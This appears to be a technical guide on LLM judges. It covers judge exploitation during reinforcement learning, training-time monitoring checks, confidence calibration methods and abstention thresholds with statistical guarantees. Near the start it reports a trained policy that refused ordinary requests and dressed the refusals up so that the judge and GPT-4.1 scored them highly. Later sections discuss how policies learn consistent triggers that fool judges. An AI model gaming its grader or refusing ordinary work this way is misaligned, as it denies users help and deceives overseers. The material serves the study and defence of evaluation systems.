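The judge with the highest agreement failed when another model was trained against it. Two other judges had almost the same agreement, 0.860 and 0.859, but only one of them failed. When the judge did not use reasoning, making it larger only delayed its exploitation by the model in training.

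The reasoning judges in the last two rows only appeared to solve the problem, as Liu and colleagues found when they read the answers. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look correct, which it did in all 100 answers they inspected. The evaluator gave these answers high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the pattern did not help. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. The policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades.

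A likely explanation is that judges trained on the evaluator's reasoning also learned its blind spots, so outputs that fooled the judge fooled the evaluator too. This would fit the third row of the table, where a reasoning judge without that training led to ordinary exploitation. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 also failed, unless strong models share some of these blind spots. Reasoning raised agreement before fine-tuning and made the judges harder to exploit in obvious ways, but the remaining exploitation was harder to detect because the judge's and evaluator's scores rose together.

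### Re-testing during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check that developers could adopt. Every 20 steps, the current policy answers a fixed set of questions unlike those it trains on, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The developer tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, and the reward on the training task. The developer can use this reward to tell whether a defence has merely slowed training down. Wang and colleagues saw exploitation begin as early as step 68, so checking every 20 steps would allow about three checks before then.

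*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, so a growing gap between the scores is good evidence of exploitation. But exploitation can also occur without a gap, because the stronger judge's errors can grow during training too, as Liu and colleagues found. The outside evaluator should therefore supply neither rewards nor labels for training the judge, and people have to read some of the answers.

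For the health assistant, physicians might read 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed every 100 training steps. At the initial error rates, about 0.55% of passed answers are unsafe, so the physicians would expect to find one or two. If they stop training when they find six or more, each check has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm. If 5% of passed answers had become unsafe, they would almost certainly find at least six, but at 2% the chance would be only 55%. To recalculate J, they also need to label a sample of the rejected answers and weight the two samples by the number of answers each represents.

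The developer should decide before training which results will stop it:

- The judge's score keeps rising while the outside evaluator's score stalls or falls.
- The share of new credits that the outside evaluator rejects goes up from one check to the next.
- One phrase, format or type of answer spreads among the highest-scoring outputs. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation by combining this sign with the gap between scores.
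- Both scores suddenly rise much faster. In Liu and colleagues' experiment this happened after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably found their deception.
- The physicians' sample exceeds its limit, or J on current outputs approaches zero.

If a panel of strong judges is too expensive to run often, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a measure that needs only the policy. The developer adds the criteria to the policy's prompt, samples answers, and checks how much less probable the same answers are under the policy without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria. In their four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

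After stopping training, the developer can go back to the checkpoint that the outside evaluator and the physicians rated best, add the new failures to the judge's training data, and retrain the judge. The developer then runs a fresh search against the retrained judge, with new test questions, before the policy resumes training. The policy should restart from a checkpoint at which the trigger was still rare, because training with a better judge may not remove a trigger the policy has already learned.

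## Estimating how uncertain a single verdict is

An error rate is an average over many verdicts. Of the 9,075 answers that the health judge passes, about one in 180 is unsafe, but the risk varies between answers. A confidence score estimates the probability that one particular verdict is right, usually as a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are accurate, the developer can rely on the verdicts with high scores and have someone check the rest.

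### Disagreement between people and gaps in the judge's knowledge

A score can be low because experts disagree about the answer or because the judge lacks the information to assess it. Suppose the assistant tells a user with mild back pain to wait two weeks before seeing a doctor. Three of five physicians call this safe and two don't, because they disagree about how long is too long. In another answer, the assistant approves St John's wort for someone who takes ciclosporin after a kidney transplant. All five physicians reject that answer because the herb can stop the medicine from working, but the judge has no information about the interaction. The judge might give both answers a 60% chance of being safe.

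In the first case, the people responsible for the standard have to decide what it requires, or decide that any split counts as a rejection. Neither a more knowledgeable judge nor a sixth physician would settle it. The second case has a right answer, which a reference on drug interactions, a stronger judge or one well-informed physician can supply. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Low confidence should flag probable errors when a question has a correct answer, and show where people may reasonably differ when it is a matter of preference.

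Disagreement between people also limits how confident a judge should be. If 60% of all physicians would call an answer safe, a majority of a random panel of five will call it safe 68% of the time. Even a judge that estimated the 60% exactly should be only 68% confident in predicting the panel's verdict.

A low confidence score doesn't show why the judge is uncertain. To find out, the developer can have several people independently label a sample of low-confidence cases. If they agree, the judge lacks something that people know. If they disagree, the written rule probably needs revising.

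### Checking whether the scores are right

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts labelled verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the developer tests the health judge on 1,000 difficult answers.

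| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.07. Because the judge is overconfident in every bin, this is also the difference between its average confidence (90%) and its accuracy (83%).

A judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.83 would have an ECE of zero on this test, but its scores would be useless for finding the wrong verdicts. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random right verdict has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, and it is 0.68 for the data in the table.

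The developer can improve the ECE without improving the AUROC. Replacing the three confidence levels with 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 would reduce the ECE to zero on these answers and leave the AUROC at 0.68. The AUROC therefore matters more for deciding which verdicts to check first, and the ECE matters more if someone reads the score as a probability.

A low ECE can also hide a problem with one type of verdict. In the original example, the judge is right on 94.75% of the 10,000 answers. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.95, its ECE would be 0.0025, which looks almost perfect. But 99.4% of its passes are right, compared with only 49% of its rejections. The developer should calculate both measures separately for passes and rejections.

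ECE also depends heavily on how difficult the test is. A judge whose stated confidence is always 95% has an ECE of 0.01 on a test where it is right 94% of the time and 0.30 on one where it is right 65% of the time. Comparing the ECE of two judges therefore partly compares their accuracy.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated sampling

The methods for obtaining a score differ in what they need and what they cost.

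| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Any generative judge | A few more tokens |
| Repeated sampling | Any generative judge with random sampling | Typically nine more verdicts |
| Simulated annotators | Token probabilities and examples labelled by people | About four more verdicts, with longer prompts |
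| Panel of judges | Several different judges | One verdict per added judge |
| Probe on internal activations | Access to the model's internals and many labelled verdicts | Very little |
| Conformal interval | Human scores for a calibration set | Very little |

The first method uses the probability of the verdict word as the confidence. This needs no further computation, but many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities, as Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. For stated confidence, the developer prompts the judge to give a number along with its verdict. For repeated sampling, the developer runs the same prompt several times and counts how many verdicts agree.

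*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared these three methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The table shows the ECE for five of the 14 judges it tested. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models.

| Judge | Accuracy with stated confidence | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: ten samples | ECE: token probability |
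|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | Not measured |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A judge that was always completely certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate. GPT-4.1 with ten samples came close to this, with an error rate of 37% and an ECE of 0.35. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was well below its error rate, so its advantage isn't only due to accuracy. The results for the weakest judges are harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B picked the right answer out of two less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so either the pairs systematically mislead weak judges or the scoring counts some other failures as errors.

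Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time with either method, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly twice as high when it was sampled ten times as when it was asked to state its confidence as a number. It must have given almost the same verdict all ten times, whether right or wrong, although it expressed more doubt when asked for a number. Repeated sampling measures how stable a verdict is, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong one.

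*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models on reasoning tasks. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests but substantially underconfident on easy ones. These were not judging tasks, but if judges behave the same way, a correction that the developer fits on ordinary answers will be wrong for hostile ones.

### Simulated annotators

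*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) estimates a judge's confidence by simulating a group of annotators. The method puts five examples labelled by one annotator in the judge's prompt and records the probability of each verdict. It repeats this for four other annotators and averages the probabilities. Suppose the annotators are physicians and the five prompts give "safe" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30. The verdict is "safe" with a confidence of 0.68, the average of the five.

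Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chat responses from AlpacaEval and pairs of summaries from TL;DR. They also ran it with random labels on the examples, and with the majority label in place of each person's own. The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo.

| Confidence method | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
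| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Examples with majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Examples with individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators more than halved the ECE on AlpacaEval, from 0.217 to 0.095. But random labels alone reduced it to 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement came from varying the examples in the prompt, not from annotators' opinions. On TL;DR, random labels also produced most of the improvement in ECE but hardly changed the AUROC, which improved only with real labels. Majority labels did almost as well as individual ones, which helps developers whose old data doesn't record who gave each label.

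The method also helped weaker judges. Mistral-7B's AUROC on AlpacaEval rose from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.632. That is about the same as GPT-4-turbo's AUROC with token probabilities.

Jung and colleagues tested three old models, none of which reasons at length before its verdict. The probability of a reasoning judge's verdict depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the developer would have to generate new reasoning for each simulated annotator. Simulating annotators is also better suited to capturing disagreement between people than to detecting missing knowledge. Five simulated physicians can disagree about how long a patient should wait, but if the underlying model has no information about St John's wort, all five lack it.

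### Probes on the judge's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Radharapu and colleagues train a probe, a simple linear model, to estimate from these numbers whether a verdict is right. The probe reads the activations at the last token, and training minimises the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the estimated probability that the verdict is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the verdict is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If verdicts of some kind are right 70% of the time, the average cost is lowest at an estimate of 0.7, so this loss rewards good calibration.

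The probe uses about a tenth of the compute needed to draw ten samples. The judge needs no retraining, but the developer needs many labelled verdicts and access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Radharapu and colleagues took their labelled verdicts from a dataset of about 23,000 pairs. The table shows the ECE on two tests that the probes had not seen in training. J1 is a judge fine-tuned to reason before its verdict, and GPT-OSS is a general reasoning model.

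| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| J1 Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, JudgeBench | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, RewardBench | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

The probes were clearly better for two of the three judges on JudgeBench. For GPT-OSS, the ranking depends on the measure, and the probe did best on the one that Radharapu and colleagues prefer to ECE. On RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate, the probes did worst in every row because their estimates were too low. Stated confidence looked good there mainly because a judge that always claims to be right is seldom wrong on an easy test.

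Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution is desirable in areas such as medical advice, where a wrong acceptance can do serious harm. They also found that the verdicts with the highest probe scores were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, though there were fewer of them. But cautious scores send more correct verdicts to reviewers, and lowering every score by the same amount does not help identify the wrong ones. The developer should refit the probe, or at least rescale its scores, on answers like those the judge will evaluate.

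Developers can also combine several scores. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average and tune the weights on graded answers. In their tests on the factual accuracy of answers, the combination usually did better than any single score. The ranking of the individual scores changed from one dataset to another, so a developer can't assume that the score that did best elsewhere will do best on their own data.

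### Why nine judges provide about two votes

If several judges agree, a mistake seems less likely, but how much less depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

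The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The standard formula for correlated votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. However many similar judges a developer adds, the total cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The same correlation would make agreement between two health judges far less reassuring. Suppose each passes 10% of the unsafe answers. If their errors were independent, both would pass 1%, or 5 of the 500. With a correlation of 0.39 on unsafe answers, both would pass

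0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5%,

or about 23.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, this error rate would have been about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority verdict was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong, though unanimity is weak evidence that it is right.

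Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason before giving their verdicts raised the average correlation to 0.456. Of the more sophisticated voting rules, the best stable one closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

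The judges' shared errors don't seem to come only from ambiguous items, where they might have held a reasonable minority opinion. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided the equivalent of only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote among 100 people, they provided 1.99. The panel's disagreement also tracked human disagreement only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.30, so a developer can't assume that people would disagree about a case just because the judges do.

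On the main task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer needs labelled cases to know which judge is best.

A panel may provide more information if the judges' explanations are used as well as their verdicts. Tian and colleagues gave both to another model, which made the decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy on JudgeBench was 86.3% and the ECE was 0.06, compared with 80.0% and 0.11 for a majority vote. However, DeepSeek-R1 on its own reached 85.4% and 0.07 with ten samples, and the difference in accuracy is only three of the 350 pairs. The choice of the deciding model also matters, since GPT-4o was right only 49.7% of the time in the same role.

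### Intervals for numerical scores

For a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5, the developer can use conformal prediction to express its uncertainty about a score as an interval that probably contains the human score.

1. People and the judge both score *n* answers that played no part in building the judge.
2. For each answer, the developer calculates the absolute difference between the two scores.
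3. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the differences from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new answer, the interval runs from the judge's score minus q to the judge's score plus q.

With 99 answers and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest difference. If q is 1.2 and the judge gives a new answer 3.6, the interval is 2.4 to 4.8. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts such intervals to whole ratings. If people give only whole ratings, rounding inwards to 3–4 removes no possible rating from the interval. Rounding outwards to 2–5 makes a miss less likely.

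The method works because the new answer's difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 differences, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the new answer to come from the same source as the calibration answers. Attacks and training a policy against the judge both break this condition.

The 90% is also an average over all answers. In the health example, only 5% of answers are unsafe, so the intervals could miss the human score for every unsafe answer and still contain it for 95% of all answers.

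The simple version gives every interval the same width, so it can't show which scores are more uncertain. Sheng and colleagues therefore tested methods that also use the probability the judge assigned to each possible rating. In one method, conformalized quantile regression, a small model predicts a lower and an upper limit from these probabilities, and the calibration step then adjusts all the intervals by the same amount. The interval is usually wider when the judge's probability is spread over several ratings.

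Sheng and colleagues aimed for intervals that contain the human score 90% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, quantile regression met this target on summaries, with an average width of 1.15 points for factual consistency and 2.87 for coherence. For reasoning about a reading passage, the average width was 3.53 on a scale that spans only 4 points, so the intervals excluded almost no scores. Another method narrowed the intervals to 2.54 points, but they contained the human score only 73% of the time. A reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had similar widths on the summaries (1.16 and 2.67). The developer should check on further labelled answers that the intervals contain the human score as often as intended and are narrow enough to be useful.

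*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges by taking a weighted average of their limits, then recalibrating the result on separate answers. The weights depend partly on each judge's past agreement with the others, which is risky if the judges share mistakes. Developers should implement the version in the paper's proof, which sorts the differences from the smallest, because the earlier description counts from the largest and would give intervals that are far too narrow.

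### Can uncertainty reveal manipulation?

Disagreement between judges might help reveal a manipulated answer. Bukharin and colleagues measured this with the two reward models from their synthetic test. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their trained attacker, so the attacker's responses were usually worse when the models disagreed more.

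The second figure is encouraging, since it shows that extreme disagreement between the two models is a good sign of a bad response. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a similar result, in which responses that split the judges were mostly incorrect. But the attack experiment doesn't show that manipulated responses usually cause disagreement, because the attacker earned its reward by causing it. Someone who only wants a bad answer accepted gains nothing by making a second judge reject it. To learn how many manipulated answers don't cause disagreement, a developer has to check the answers that both judges accepted.

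The hardest case is an error that the judge makes confidently every time. If the health judge passes every unsafe answer that is written in an assured tone, it will give such an answer the same wrong verdict ten times out of ten. The confidence is then 1.0, and a majority vote doesn't correct the error.

Training a policy may make this problem worse by favouring consistent errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time. A trigger that always works earns more reward, and this probably holds beyond that single controlled setting. If so, policies would tend to learn to exploit the errors that repeated sampling can't detect.

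The other methods have a better chance only if they rely on something the manipulation doesn't affect. A second judge helps if it doesn't share the weakness. A probe might detect a difference in the activations, but Radharapu and colleagues tested theirs on new benchmarks, not on manipulated answers. Stated confidence is less promising, because the text that misleads the judge can also influence the confidence it reports.

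Another option is to reword the answer before the judge reads it a second time. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy learned to earn higher scores from a reward model that grades the steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the responses, 43% of the gain disappeared. For the health judge, a second model could restate each answer in a neutral tone. If the judge passes the original and rejects the restatement, the tone probably influenced the verdict. The second model may soften dangerous advice as it rewrites, so someone has to check a sample of the restatements for changes in meaning. Rephrasing only exposes errors that depend on wording. If the judge has no information about St John's wort and ciclosporin, it can pass that answer in any tone, with the same confidence each time.

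## Setting the threshold at which the judge abstains

In selective evaluation, the system accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a set threshold; otherwise, the judge abstains. Coverage is the share of cases that the judge decides. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the accepted verdicts but lower coverage, so more cases have to be decided another way.

Setting the judge's confidence threshold at 0.9 ensures that at least 90% of accepted verdicts agree with people only if the judge is well calibrated, and most judges are overconfident. It is safer to choose the threshold using a calibration set of human-labelled cases kept out of training. Jung and colleagues showed how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

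### Deriving the guarantee

The developer first chooses two numbers. The risk level α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the accepted verdicts. The error level δ is the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold whose disagreement rate exceeds α because the calibration set happened to be too easy.

At a given threshold, suppose the judge decides *n* of the calibration cases and disagrees with the human label on *k* of them. The raw rate *k*/*n* may be low by luck, so the method replaces it with an exact upper bound:

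R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in *n* independent cases when the true rate is R. At any true rate above R⁺, the chance of seeing as few disagreements as those observed would be less than δ. A threshold passes if R⁺ is at most α.

Suppose physicians have labelled 300 difficult answers from the health assistant, and the developer sets both α and δ to 0.1.

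| Confidence required | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Raw rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.2% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 260 | 23 | 8.8% | 11.5% | Fails |

The developer therefore uses 0.90, which gives a coverage of 200 / 300, or 67%. A threshold of 0.85 fails although its raw disagreement rate, 23 / 260, is below 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a sample of 260 would contain 23 or fewer disagreements about 31% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. The 0.85 threshold would have passed with 19 disagreements.

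The developer tests the thresholds in order, starting at the strictest and moving down one step at a time, then stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that it should fail. If the developer tested 50 thresholds in any order and kept the loosest one that passed, these chances could add up. Testing in order prevents this, because the developer can only end up with a bad threshold if the strictest bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

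The first threshold can pass only if it accepts enough cases. With α and δ both at 0.1, it needs at least 22 accepted verdicts, even with no disagreements.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge's accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate of at least 1 − α. The probability is over random draws of the calibration set. If δ = 0.1 and 1,000 developers each calibrated on their own random sample, about 900 or more would get a threshold that meets the target. The rest would get one that doesn't, and they couldn't tell from their calibration results. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group, so an individual verdict may have less than a 1 − α chance of being right.

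### Cascades of judges and how often they met the target

Jung and colleagues combine this procedure with a cascade, in which a cheap judge sees each case first and passes the case to a stronger judge if its confidence is too low. They used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, which the developer calibrates only on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Those cases are harder than average, so a threshold chosen on ordinary cases would be too low for them.

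With three judges, each calibration uses δ / 3, so the chance that at least one of the three thresholds is bad is at most δ. If all three are good, the error rate of the whole cascade is also within α, because it is a weighted average of the three judges' rates. The stricter δ reduces coverage somewhat, although the threshold of 0.90 in the health example would still pass, with a bound of 9.4%.

The researchers tested the cascade on pairs of summaries from TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, and on pairs of chat responses from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%. They calibrated on 500 cases with δ at 0.1 and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows coverage and the share of runs in which the accepted verdicts met the target.

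| Method | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: target met | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with an acceptable raw rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

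Both success rates for the cascade are just above the guaranteed 90%. Setting the threshold from the raw rate on a calibration set met the target only about half the time, as expected for a rule that leaves no margin. The two methods had similar coverage, so the cascade's extra reliability came with little loss of coverage here.

The 42.0% for the uncalibrated threshold looks too high. In the paper's accuracy test, GPT-4 agreed with people on at most 79% of the TL;DR pairs. If it accepts 89.6% of the pairs, it can agree with people on at most 79 / 89.6, or 88%, of those, which is below the target. The 0.1% on Chatbot Arena is probably a better guide to how this rule performs.

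The cascade was often cheaper as well. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted decisions, but the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case when it used five simulated annotators. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much. The four extra annotators raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

A current model would probably decide more cases at the same target. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is, but a poor judge, or one whose confidence scores don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, gets low coverage. When Mistral-7B was the only judge on Chatbot Arena, its coverage was 0.0% even under the raw-rate rule.

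The cascade in Jung and colleagues' paper escalates cases only to stronger models, not to people. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains, as it did on 44% of the TL;DR pairs and 37% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. People found these pairs harder too. When three to five annotators labelled each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 81.5% chose the majority answer on pairs where the cascade abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others.

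#### A weaker promise with higher coverage

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a more lenient test, in which a threshold passes if there are at most α*n* − 1 disagreements. In the health example, this allows 25 disagreements in 260 accepted verdicts. The threshold of 0.85 has 23, so it passes, and coverage rises from 67% to 87%.

In exchange, the error rate stays within α only on average over all possible calibration sets. In tests on three benchmarks with α at 0.1, the average error rate over 1,000 splits was 9.7% to 9.9%. An average that close to the limit suggests that many of the splits exceeded it. This may be acceptable to someone who recalibrates for every new benchmark, because the high and low error rates average out. The developer of the health judge calibrates once and relies on that threshold for months, so the stronger guarantee is more suitable.

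*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses a method similar to that of *SCOPE* and sends undecided pairs to people. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends guarantees from pairs to larger sets of candidates. The pairwise method also works unchanged for a judge that passes or fails single answers, because the calculation uses only whether each accepted verdict agreed with the human label.

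### Routing from a reward model to a strong judge

The same idea can save money during training, where a reward model scores huge numbers of responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small reward model that compares two responses and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If this measure of uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. Otherwise the reward model does. Uncertainty that comes from disagreement between people doesn't count towards the threshold.

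To check that the uncertainty estimate was useful, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged 42.5% of the pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response tends to have the more appealing style.

| Who decides | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy part | RM-Bench, hard part |
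|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% | 87.2% | 44.9% |
| Random routing | 89.1% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 59.1% |
| Routing by uncertainty | 91.6% | 81.9% | 93.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 92.3% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 78.9% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing everywhere. On RewardBench it recovered most of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in about 55% of the time. But on the hard part of RM-Bench it closed only 60% of the gap between the two judges, compared with 94% on the easy part. Many of the remaining errors there must be pairs on which the reward model scored the more attractive style higher with low uncertainty, so they never reached DeepSeek-R1. A policy could learn to exploit these errors.

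Xu and colleagues trained a policy with this system, sending 18.3% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and it won 29.8% of its comparisons on a chat benchmark. Training with random routing gave a win rate of 28.5%, and training with the reward model alone gave 28.1%, so the benefit was small. The method doesn't guarantee an error rate, because the researchers set the thresholds by hand instead of calibrating them. A developer could add a guarantee by treating the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 as a two-judge cascade.

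### Looking for evidence before abstaining

If the judge lacks a fact, another model may lack it too, but a web search may find it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad let a judge of factual answers search the web before abstaining. The judge first uses only its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the judge abstains. The developer calibrates the two thresholds together, using the same kind of exact bound as Jung and colleagues.

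With Qwen3-8B as the judge and an error limit of 20%, this raised coverage on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 7% to 82%. On two other question sets, the researchers also compared the search with second steps that added no evidence.

| Second step | TriviaQA: coverage | HotpotQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5% |
| The judge checks its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| The search prompt, with no results in it | 83% | 57% |
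| The search prompt, with three results | 100% | 74% |

The paper attributes the gain to the search results and states that coverage on HotpotQA was at most 7% without them, but its own table shows 57% without them. About three quarters of the improvement on HotpotQA came from asking again with a different prompt. Searching also helped, raising the judge's accuracy on that dataset from 58% to 76% before any abstention. A developer should still try a better prompt before paying for searches.

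The guarantee behind the 82% also doesn't fully hold, because the researchers tried every pair of thresholds on the calibration set and kept the pair with the highest coverage. This makes it much more likely that a pair passes by chance than if the pairs were tested in a fixed order. When they corrected for this by dividing δ by the number of pairs, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA. The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases, and the average error rates in the uncorrected tests stayed below the limit. A developer who wants the full guarantee can fix, say, five values for each threshold in advance and divide δ by 25 instead of by up to a million.

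The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels. In the main experiments, another language model rather than a person decided whether each answer matched the reference, so the results show agreement with that model. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, coverage on NQ-Open was 81% with the labelling model's labels but 11% when an answer had to match the reference exactly. An exact match is too strict for free text, but the difference shows that coverage depends heavily on who or what supplies the labels.

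For the health judge, a search could find the interaction between St John's wort and ciclosporin that the judge doesn't know about. But an error limit of 20% is far too high for medical advice, and with a limit of 5%, coverage on NQ-Open was zero for all four judges. Searching also raised the judge's uncertainty in 14–29% of cases, for example because the sources disagreed. The second threshold can then stop the judge from relying on evidence that didn't help.

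### How the guarantee can fail

#### A subgroup with many errors

A limit on the average error rate allows much higher rates in small groups of questions. Suppose 20 of the 200 accepted verdicts in the health example concern medicines in pregnancy, and the judge disagrees with the physicians on 9 of these and on 2 of the other 180. The overall rate is still 5.5% and the threshold still passes, but the judge is wrong on 45% of the pregnancy questions.

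The developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group that matters, but this takes more labels. To cover ten groups with a total δ of 0.1, each group gets a δ of 0.01 and needs at least 44 accepted verdicts without a disagreement, or 440 in all. The developer should also choose the groups before looking at the errors, because a search for bad groups afterwards will find some that look bad only by chance.

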